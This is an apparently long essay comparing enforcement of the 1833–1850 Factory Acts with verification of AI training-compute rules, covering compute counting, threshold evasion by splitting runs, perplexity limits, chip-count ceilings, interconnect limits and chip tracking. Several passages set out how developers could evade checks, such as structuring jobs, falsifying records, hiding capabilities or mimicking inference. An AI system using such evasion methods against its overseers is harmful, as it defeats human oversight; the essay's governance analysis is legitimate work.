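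An inspectorate of that size could perhaps have done this with the most suspect mills. But Bracewell's lawyers took up so much of the court's time that it reached only four convictions before it adjourned. At Hopgood's rate, the fines for those four would have totalled less than £6.

### Officers who took money

The chance of conviction also depended on which officer visited the mill. The first inspectors got their posts through political patronage, and Cawood thinks many of their superintendents did too. Horner had five superintendents by the end of 1836. Two of them, Heathcote and Trimmer, received official cautions in 1837 for refusing to carry out his instructions. Heathcote had failed to account promptly for fines from one case, and Trimmer appeared to be pocketing the fines from another. Trimmer nevertheless stayed in the service until about 1847, when he lost his post after a conviction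 for assault.

The worst case was Daniel Webster, a superintendent in Saunders's district who became notorious for favouritism and corruption. He twice persuaded the Home Secretary to transfer him to another region. The second move put him under Horner in 1839, and within a year he was out of the service for taking money from mill owners. The Home Secretary, Lord John Russell, replaced him with Miles, who did no work and claimed two weeks' wages when he was dismissed. Russell then appointed the man Horner had wanted.

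Horner tried to remove both corrupt officers and the temptations they faced. In August 1837 he told his superintendents never to accept any part of a fine and to let people know that they had no personal interest in a prosecution. Before 1833, informers could keep half of the fine. In 1844 he persuaded the government to pay his officers' travel costs and 12s. towards their expenses when they had to stay away from home, so that they depended less on the hospitality of the owners they inspected. The inspectors also won pensions for themselves and their staff. In 1859, near the end of his career, Horner forced a corrupt sub-inspector to resign but did not consult the Home Secretary, who was furious.

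A lax inspector was harder to deal with, because each of the four had sole charge of his district. Stuart, in Scotland, preferred what he called "remonstrances" to prosecution. According to Cawood, he held meetings of the inspectors when Horner was away to agree on milder decisions, and he lobbied Home Secretaries to reduce penalties that his colleagues had won in court. Martin calls him "lax and possibly corrupt". Cawood reports frequent suggestions that he was open to bribes or social influence, but cites no proof of either. Stuart remained an inspector until he died in 1849.

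The prosecution figures also require caution. A district might have few prosecutions because its mills obeyed the law, because its inspector was good at persuasion or because somebody had bribed him to ignore violations.

### Mills that had their own reasons to change

Some economists doubt that the inspectors did much to change the mills. In *Factory Regulation* (1977), Howard Marvel argued that the large steam-powered mills gained from the 1833 Act because it did more harm to their smaller, water-powered competitors, which needed long days to make up for time lost when water was low. Water mills also relied more on children, who by one estimate were 21 per cent of their workers, compared with 14 per cent in steam mills. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, describes the small mills and water mills of 1833 as the worst in every respect and already dying out.

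Marvel's argument helps explain why some manufacturers asked for inspectors. It fits less well with the Act's allowance for water mills to make up lost time, or with Martin's judgement that most mill owners in 1833 were hostile to the Act or ambivalent about it. Even if Marvel is right, the large mills would have gained little unless someone made the small ones obey, so an owner who kept the law because it hurt his rivals still had an interest in effective inspection.

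Nardinelli argues more broadly that the Factory Acts did not cause the long-term decline in child labour. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he writes that new technology reduced the demand for children's work and rising incomes reduced the supply. The timing partly supports this. A survey of 143 water mills in 1788 found that children made up two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery. By 1835, before the inspectors had fully enforced the new Act, workers under eighteen made up 43 per cent of the workforce in 982 mills. The fall is large, though the two surveys did not cover the same kinds of mill or worker.

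Other historians read the evidence differently. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) contrasts Nardinelli's early decline, based on parliamentary inquiries, with Jane Humphries's conclusion from working-class autobiographies that child labour intensified during the central period of the Industrial Revolution. It matches children named in factories' age certificates and school records with the 1851 census, and finds that the census missed a third of children's factory employment. On this evidence, neither new technology nor the early Acts reduced the number of factory children quickly or effectively.

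The number of children in the mills is a poor measure of whether owners obeyed the law, because a mill could employ more children than before and still comply, or employ fewer and break the law by overworking them all.

### Before and after 1850

The record supports the claim that breaches were common in Lancashire before 1850. Horner's burst of prosecutions in 1836 came before anyone had worked relays on a large scale. The record does not show how many mills broke the law, and Horner's proceedings covered missing paperwork as well as overwork.

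Complaints continued after 1850. In 1859 the House of Commons printed a memorial about "systematic violations" of the Acts, together with suggestions from Horner, and inspectors were still prosecuting owners over Saturday afternoon work in 1863. But the violations involved less time. Inspectors who had complained of relays in the late 1840s complained in the 1850s mostly of stolen minutes and half-hours, because it had become much harder for owners to hide two or three extra hours.

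Mill owners' own campaigns also suggest that the fixed working day had become less of a grievance by 1855. That year a group of them formed an association, with Ashworth as president, which denounced Horner's "vindictive spirit" and petitioned for his removal. The government refused. By then their main quarrel with him was over the fencing of dangerous machinery. Martin finds that the Acts won wider approval among textile employers from the late 1840s, especially those with large mills. Horner gave employers little credit for any improvement, and when he retired in 1859 he told Chadwick that nine-tenths of those who employed children cared nothing about them.

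## Counting a training run, and where the count fails

Exceeding the ten-hour limit was an offence, whereas most present rules on training compute only impose duties on the developers of models above a threshold, as the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed would have done.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and presumes that a general-purpose model above this has "high-impact capabilities". The company providing such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The company must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses 10^26, the same number as the vetoed bill.

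A company breaks the European rule on notice by failing to give notice in time. To prove a breach, an official therefore needs both the total and the date on which the company knew what the total would be. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training began, on the grounds that nobody spends so much money on a run without planning it. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

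They recommended that a developer give notice once it had decided how much compute to allocate, again after training, and again when the model was final. The first notice would give the length of the run, the number and type of chips, how fully the developer expected to use them, and the basic dimensions of the model. Like the timetable that mills had to post from 1844, it would commit the developer to figures in advance.

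Regulators will not learn much from experience with these rules about whether they could enforce a cap on compute, because a cap would give developers a much stronger reason to cheat. A developer that hides a run from the Commission avoids some testing and scrutiny, but one that hid a run under a cap would gain a model that its rivals were not allowed to build.

### Two ways to count

A developer can count the operations in a training run from the hardware:

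operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve. They lose the rest mostly by waiting for data and for each other.

The other method starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the model takes about four more operations per parameter for each token.

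| Method | Figures for an imaginary run | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Model | 5 × 10^11 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 |

This run is six times over the European threshold and well short of the Californian one.

The two methods seldom agree so closely. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, in which the methods differed by a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. At the upper end, two honest counts of the same run would differ by a factor of about two. They recommend that developers report both figures, and combine them by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product.

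The paper treats errors of this size as minor because legislators set thresholds at powers of ten. That is reasonable for most models, but not for one near a threshold. If a developer counts 8 × 10^24 operations from the model and 1.12 × 10^25 from the hardware, the two figures fall on either side of the European threshold. Their geometric mean is 9.5 × 10^24, so the developer would have no obligations. A regulator would probably hesitate to prosecute over so small a difference, as the Blackburn magistrates would have hesitated over a few minutes of overwork.

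An outsider could also make a larger mistake with the hardware formula. Chips can work with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and they typically do twice as many operations a second with the 8-bit ones. If the imaginary run used 16-bit numbers, an inspector who took the chips' 8-bit speed from the manufacturer's data sheet would get 1.2 × 10^26 operations and wrongly conclude that the developer had passed the Californian threshold.

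An inspector could count the chips and look up their speed. He would need the developer's logs for the utilisation and the number of days, and would also depend on the developer for the parameter and token counts. The imaginary cluster performs 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so it reaches 10^25 operations after about fourteen and a half days. Inspectors visiting on the fourteenth and sixteenth days would see the same racks doing the same work, although the model had passed the threshold in between.

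Erben and colleagues suggest that a significant gap between a developer's two figures may be a sign of non-compliance. Comparing them should catch careless arithmetic, as well as a developer who falsifies one set of records and forgets the other. It cannot catch a developer who falsifies both consistently, because the figures will then agree.

Even a count of chips can be wrong. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that sent servers to China illegally and put non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in their place for inspectors to see. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors who counted the replicas would have left with the wrong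 number, as Horner did at Earby. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works.

### What belongs in the total

Counting a training run requires deciding which computing was part of it. A recital to the AI Act includes computing used for activities and methods intended to enhance a model's capabilities before its release. This could cover many things developers do, such as running trial versions, generating artificial text to train on and using one model to grade another's answers.

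Erben and colleagues propose counting all computing that directly changes the parameters of the model the developer finally releases, as well as work that produces material useful only to that model. They leave out abandoned experiments, which they regard as general research, and data that a developer could reuse to train other models.

This choice makes a large difference in the study's example, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. The system used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count that left out the games would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computing. The study counts the games because the positions the system generated at that point in its training would have been much less useful for training a different system.

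By the same reasoning, the study leaves out most text that one language model writes to train another, because other developers could use it too. But the study acknowledges that the recital lists generating synthetic data among the activities that enhance capabilities. A developer that follows the study could therefore report a much lower total than one that follows the recital, and both could claim to be honest.

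The study also suggests letting a developer leave small items out of its detailed report if it certifies that together they make up less than 20 per cent of the total. This would save a lot of bookkeeping. But a developer that reported 8.5 × 10^24 operations and left out 19 per cent of its computing would have used about 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold.

Erben and colleagues warn that any definition will encourage designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. Some mill owners who used relays did this with section 26 of the 1844 Act. Definitions based on compute are more vulnerable, because AI developers may adopt a new way of training within a year, while mills changed their methods slowly.

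### Seven jobs below the threshold

Compute structuring works because a compute threshold is a limit on a running total. Suppose the imaginary cluster runs seven jobs of 9 × 10^24 operations, one after another, all contributing to the same model. Each takes about thirteen days and is below the European threshold, but together they come to 6.3 × 10^25 operations, over six times the threshold.

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, so dividing the work does not excuse the developer from its duties, but it does make the total harder to find. A developer could also divide the work between data centres or cloud companies, or describe it as something other than training. Each cloud company might then hold an accurate record of a job that broke no rule, just as two mills that shared a worker could each accurately record legal hours.

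Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this with bank customers who break up a large payment to avoid a reporting rule. They think that cloud companies could detect it, given five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies are able to run the largest training jobs.
2. These companies can record how many chips each job uses, for how long, how many operations it performs and how much data it moves, without reading the customer's code or data.
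3. They can establish who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs, and who is running them, to each other or to a central regulator.
5. A developer wants its new model within about eighteen months.

In the first of two detection stages, a cloud company compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed at which the machines exchange data. It classes a job that exceeds all three as training and one that exceeds only some of them as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist would set the threshold for total operations a hundred times lower, at 10^24, so that the screen also detects the parts of a run that has been split up.

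In the second stage, the company adds up all of a customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, then those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data, and then combinations of the two. If a sum exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined rate is too high, the company marks the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job would not defeat the screen, because a developer can add irrelevant activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs. The rate matters most, and they would set the limit so low that training a frontier model under it would take at least three or four years, by which time other developers would have built more advanced ones. A run of 10^26 operations spread over three years needs about 10^18 a second, or roughly 2,600 of the chips in the imaginary cluster. A cloud company can see at any moment whether a customer is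 using more than that. A physical limit on clusters would have the same advantage.

A rate this low would produce many false alarms, because companies also use thousands of chips for lawful purposes, such as answering the public's questions with finished models. Seferis and Fist accept this because they think a few unnecessary inspections are better than missing a dangerous run. But their method still ends with an inspector having to find out what the customer was doing, and they say little about how the inspector would do that.

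The method also depends on demanding assumptions. It relies on a cloud company keeping records on its customers, but a developer with its own data centres would record its own jobs, much as mill owners kept their own registers. The sums in the second stage cover one customer at a time, so they work only if the cloud company knows which accounts belong to the same developer.

Sharing the records is harder still. Seferis and Fist say that the fourth assumption is only partly in place, and that the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators any right to cloud companies' data. Avellar and Grunewald consider a related measure, auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies supply to each customer. They rate its effectiveness for export controls as medium, and no one yet uses it for that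 purpose.

Seferis and Fist have not tried their method on real jobs either. They support it by reasoning through how a developer might evade it, and they note that public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training. Their title claims only that detection is likely to be feasible, which seems about right for a company that rents its chips from cooperative suppliers.

Seferis and Fist say the method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a large model almost independently, because the jobs would then exchange too little data for anyone to connect them. In the experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, researchers cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold, but with models of at most a billion parameters and only 32 chips. Seferis and Fist think that even a thousandfold cut would leave visible traffic at the frontier, at regular, recognisable intervals.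 They advise governments to keep watching this research.

They also mention a danger that no compute threshold addresses. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can remove its safety training at very little cost. This would not require a large training run, so the cloud companies would have nothing to detect.

### Smaller runs, stronger models

An accurate count is useful only if the models trained with more compute are the ones regulators should worry about. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubted whether the link between compute and capability would last. He pointed to growing evidence that companies were gaining less from larger pre-training runs and were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers.

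Caputo's doubts about pre-training itself now look premature. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026 as evidence that pre-training is still improving. But Caputo was right that compute thresholds depend on a relationship that can change.

The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan credited rapid improvements in training methods.

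*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic confirmed that the low figures include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Leaving out the later stages therefore does not explain why the figures are low. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" means the largest models could have used more. He also pointed out that the figures are hard to compare with outside estimates without knowing which number format Anthropic used.

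IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish thought Anthropic trained more efficiently than most of its competitors and expected the lower threshold to affect it more, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as an attempt to burden rivals.

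Erben and colleagues had recommended the opposite change in 2025, raising Europe's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower number would catch too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They thought a threshold worked best for picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models, which a regulator with limited staff could examine properly.

The two recommendations serve different purposes. A threshold meant to pick out the leading models has to rise as the largest runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a given capability has to fall as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability shrinks to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Parliament did not have this difficulty with the ten-hour day, because the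 strain of an hour's work at a loom changed far more slowly.

Improved efficiency also weakens one of the checks in the Joint Research Centre study, which is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. If McCandlish is right about Anthropic's efficiency, its models would raise suspicion even if its figures were accurate. To rule out false reporting, a regulator would have to learn how the company trained them, which is what companies most want to keep secret.

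Some later stages of training add capability using very little compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. One stage trained it to give answers people prefer. That stage used about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the total, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was modest, but Erben and colleagues warn that such techniques can greatly improve specific abilities that matter for risk.

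Smaller runs are also easier to hide. With the imaginary cluster's chips and utilisation, completing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, while 10^25 takes about 3,200, which many more organisations can obtain. backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Nesov thought the effect on those agreements depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities required, and estimated that a model as strong as Anthropic's best might still need 10^26 operations or more.

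### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limiting something other than compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Tests use text that the model has not seen before. For each token, the tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are q₁ to qₙ, then

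log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model scored about 0.76 and began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37 per cent, and a model scoring 0.69 would give it 50 per cent.

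Pachocki proposes what he calls common limits. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified standard, and would then agree on the next limit. He would also base the limits on other measurements.

An inspector could check a perplexity limit in one sitting by measuring a model's score on a suitable text. Unlike counting operations, this would not require him to know how many chips the developer had used or for how long. In that respect a perplexity limit resembles a single-sighting limit. But he could test only the models he knew about. A factory inspector could find a woman at her loom by walking through the mill, whereas a model is a set of files, and an inspector might never learn that a better one existed.

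Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its scores. Suppose a model scores 0.91 on a passage of 100 tokens, so the logarithms add up to 91. If another company's model predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 130 tokens, its score is 91 divided by 130, or 0.70. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's range although it was no better than GPT-4.

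This is fairly easy to correct, for example by dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens. OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would not be difficult. The choice of text matters too. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal source code, which other companies cannot use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily prepare a shared test.

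They are more worried about cheating. As an extreme example, they imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing that letter a probability of zero, so a single such token in the test makes its perplexity infinite. Anyone would notice this, but they expect subtler versions exist. Competent auditors would have to read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. An inspector could take the measurement in one sitting but would need much longer to establish that it was trustworthy.

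Even an honest score can rank models wrongly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. On ten yes-or-no questions, for example, one model might get eight right, with 60 per cent confidence in every answer, and have a log-perplexity of 0.59. Another might get nine right, with 99.9 per cent confidence in every answer. Its single mistake raises its log-perplexity to 0.69, so perplexity ranks it below the first model even though it is more accurate.

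The most serious objection is that perplexity covers only pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital gives the figures he used. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training scores but reached 130, 133 and 140 points on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training score than the company's reasoning model o3 but reached only 137 points, to o3's 149.

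OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Kaplan warns that such a limit could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks might create its own safety risks.

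Larsen and colleagues add that developers could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company later broke the agreement, or somebody stole the methods, the unused discoveries would allow very fast progress. They still support the proposal because they think delay is valuable and developers could improve a common standard once they had one. They would prefer a version that also restricted research into better pre-training.

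Anthropic's alternative to a single number, as Radar Digital describes it, would combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and an estimate of how much of the work of developing new models AI already does. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes would take part. These measures come closer to capturing what regulators fear, but an inspector could not establish any of them by counting chips or looking at a clock.

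## Limits on AI computing that a single visit could check

Under the Act of 1850, the lawful working day for women had room for only ten and a half hours of work, so nobody had to add up a woman's hours. A limit on compute could work similarly. An inspector can count the chips in a cluster, but he cannot see how long they have been running. He would not need to know this if the law allowed so few chips in one cluster that reaching the forbidden total of compute would take longer than any developer would wait.

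### A ceiling on the size of a cluster

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the European and Californian thresholds. It assumes each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what developers get from Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 years | 500 years |
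| 128 | 6 years | 62 years |
| 1,000 | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9½ months |

If clusters were limited to 128 chips, an inspector who found 200 working as one cluster would have proved a breach, whatever the chips were computing. A limit of 1,000 chips would be too high to replace counting computation for the European threshold, because a cluster of that size could pass the threshold in less than ten months. Like a compute threshold, the chip limit would also have to keep falling as training methods improved.

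The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that sets a much lower threshold, but only for registration. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it with a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and would need about eighteen months to match the training of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

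An inspector who found three such servers working together in an unregistered basement would have immediate proof of an offence. Like the notice that new factories had to give the inspectors from 1844, registration would help officials find sites but would not limit what their owners did there. The proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), still limits training by the number of operations, so officials would have to check running totals at registered sites. No ceiling or register of this kind has gone beyond the proposal stage.

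A ceiling would also forbid much harmless work. A company that linked 1,000 chips to train a model far below either threshold would break the rule as clearly as one training a forbidden model. The mill workers' demand to stop the engines at night faced the same objection. But a meeting at Todmorden, quoted by Hutchins and Harrison, called restricting "the moving power" of the mills "the only efficient means" of preventing violations.

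### Groups of chips with slow outside connections

A limit on clusters needs a definition of a cluster. Ten groups of 128 chips in one hall count as one cluster rather than ten if they can work together. That depends largely on the cables between them, which an inspector can examine. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the connections between devices, along with their speed and memory, among the things officials could measure.

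Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. The chips within a group of about 128 could exchange data at full speed, typically 400 gigabits a second, but each group could exchange only one megabit a second with anything outside it. This would hinder training much more than it would hinder running finished models. When developers train a model on many groups of chips, each group usually holds a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the groups have to pool their corrections to all of the model's parameters. A group answering users' questions only has to receive and send text.

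Scher and Thiergart work out the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and the correction to each takes up two bytes, so every group has to send about 810 gigabytes at each training step, which takes about 6.2 seconds. When the same group runs the finished model, it can read about 40,000 tokens a second, of only about two bytes each.

| What a group of 128 chips is doing | Data it must send or receive each second |
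|---|---|
| Ordinary training with other groups | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13 megabytes |
| Reading users' text | 85 kilobytes |
| Proposed limit (one megabit) | 125 kilobytes |

The second row is a rough guess at what developers could achieve by combining known methods of reducing communication. Even with those methods, the limit would make training about a hundred times slower, because an exchange that should happen every ten minutes would take eighteen hours. The limit would hardly affect a group that only handled text.

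An inspector would check this by looking at the network equipment, which would have a physical switch with a slow and a fast setting. He would not need access to the developer's code, data or models. A breach would be a switch in the wrong position, a cable that bypassed it or a radio transmitter hidden among the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group of chips in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

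Someone could still turn the switch after the inspector left, so they would add security cameras and random visits. This amounts to continuous monitoring, although the cameras would record the equipment and not the company's work. Avellar and Grunewald mention one precedent, the remote-controlled cameras that United Nations weapons inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq.

The switch needs a fast setting because loading the Llama model into a group over the slow connection would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. This exception would make breaches harder to prove, as the water mills' right to make up lost time did. Officials would need some way to tell what a developer had sent while the fast connection was open, and Scher and Thiergart leave the details to later work.

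In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin reported a small test in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from a project that Scher supervised. They linked two machines with two chips each and measured the traffic between them. Training sent two to three gigabytes a second. In a separate comparison, a language model answering questions averaged about ten kilobytes a second. They concluded that a limit of one megabyte a second would keep forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, and that the limit still worked against one published method of training with little communication.

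That limit is eight times as high as the one Scher and Thiergart suggest. Making an image every two seconds produced bursts of about 700 kilobytes a second, which fit under the higher limit but would be delayed under the lower one. Short videos needed a lower rate because the chips spent much longer making each one.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the approach promising but say that their test lacked realism. It used only four chips, which are a poor guide to how thousands behave. It also measured traffic with software that the developer would install on its own machines, and the developer would have to attest that the figures were accurate and complete. An official who relied on those figures would be much like a factory inspector relying on a mill's own register. The test therefore supports the claim that training and running a model produce very different traffic, but it provides little evidence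 about whether an inspector could trust what he saw in a hostile data centre.

Scher and Thiergart think a physical version could be ready in less than two years, mostly by modifying existing equipment. Data centres would have to replace some of their networking hardware, and some might have to stop generating images and video. Because the limit depends on replaceable equipment, a government that withdrew from an agreement could quickly restore the fast connections. Progress in training large models across distant sites could make such physical limits obsolete.

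### Sites that only run models

A government could limit only some data centres and let developers declare the others as inference sites, which run finished models. Any training at a declared site would then be a breach. An inspector would have trouble recognising that breach in a single visit, because the racks would look the same and the fans would sound the same in either case. Most of the chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out.

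An inspector could check the declaration if the equipment made training impossible. Slow connections could do this. So could chips that are unable to train, because the inspector would only need to identify the chip. Scher and Thiergart report that some existing chips designed for inference lack operations that training needs. They expect a determined state to find a way around this, but think such chips could still help regulate domestic companies, which have fewer resources and are more likely to employ whistleblowers. Chips designed to be useless for training would take at least two years to develop and test, and manufacturers would then have to make enough to replace a large share of the chips in use.

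A site that only runs models might still contribute to training one. A model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning are inference, and they can take up most of the computing, as AlphaGo Zero's practice games did. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post by a researcher who spent about a week on the question, concludes that for this reason the existing prototypes for verifying inference would probably not slow training much. The post calls for stricter checks and leaves open whether they are feasible, although a later note is more optimistic about building them quickly.

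Scher and Thiergart accept part of this objection. They say that limits on connections might no longer slow developers substantially if developers started using most of their training compute to generate data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, another online post, argues more generally that officials could not detect secret AI development by checking only the total operations or the split between training and inference.

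*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could probably verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But its scheme involves building special verification hardware and installing it in the data centres, so it does not show that an inspector could check compliance today by walking round.

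The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An inspector who finds slow connections has good evidence that the site is not training a large model in the ordinary way, but much weaker evidence that it is not helping another site to train one. That inspection could be enough to enforce a rule against large training runs on the premises, but not a rule against contributing to them anywhere.

### What outsiders can see

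Horner's lit windows showed that a mill was working at night, but not how long any child inside had worked. The outside of a data centre provides similarly partial evidence. Outsiders can see the buildings, power supply and cooling equipment, and infrared images show some of the heat.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separately categorises methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. Their great advantage is that they don't require the country's permission. They work best on very large sites. In a 2025 report on American infrastructure, Anthropic expected that training a leading model in 2028 would require a five-gigawatt data centre, while running models would require a network of data centres around the country. A developer could hardly hide a site that large, and a government could ask what it was for.

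An inspector could not tell from outside whether a data centre was training a model or answering questions (inference), because a busy one uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat either way. Training tends to work the chips harder. In an illustration by Scher and Thiergart, chips average 40 per cent of their peak speed in training and 20 per cent in inference. But a developer could imitate inference by training at half speed, which would take twice as long. Researchers have identified different kinds of computing from measurements such as power use, but the operators in those studies were not trying to deceive them.

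Smaller sites may not attract attention. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about six megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than ten megawatts of capacity, and any of them could supply such a cluster. AI also accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power use in 2024, so most of the buildings an observer picked out would contain no AI chips. Liquid cooling might be a clue, but some H100s need only air cooling. No satellite would find the 16 chips in MIRI's proposed register, which would use about as much electricity as eighteen homes.

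*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Inspectors can use the images to decide where to go, but they still have to go inside, as Jones did at Bracewell's mill after the lights came on.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than data centres, which are hard to find and mostly have nothing to do with AI. Fewer than twenty factories in the world make the advanced chips that AI needs, so officials could start a list there and follow each chip to its buyer. An inspector at a data centre would then compare serial numbers with sales and import records. In one visit, the inspector could prove a breach by finding an unlisted chip, or by failing to find one that the owner was supposed to have, but would not learn what the chips had computed.

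Export control already works partly like this. Avellar and Grunewald describe on-site inspection as an established and highly effective way to check where chips are, but too expensive for routine use. American records are not ideal for this either, because they show how many chips a company has received over the years, which may differ from the number in a particular building today. The United States requires some approved data centres abroad to keep inventories and report on them twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the inventory requirement.

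They also describe a check that would spare the inspector the journey. Officials would pick a chip's serial number at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. An owner who had smuggled the chip to another country would struggle to get it back in time. Failing to produce it would break the rule and justify a visit, though it would not prove smuggling. Honest owners would lose little, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. At one American computing centre, about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 chips needed replacing each year. No government uses this method for chip exports yet.

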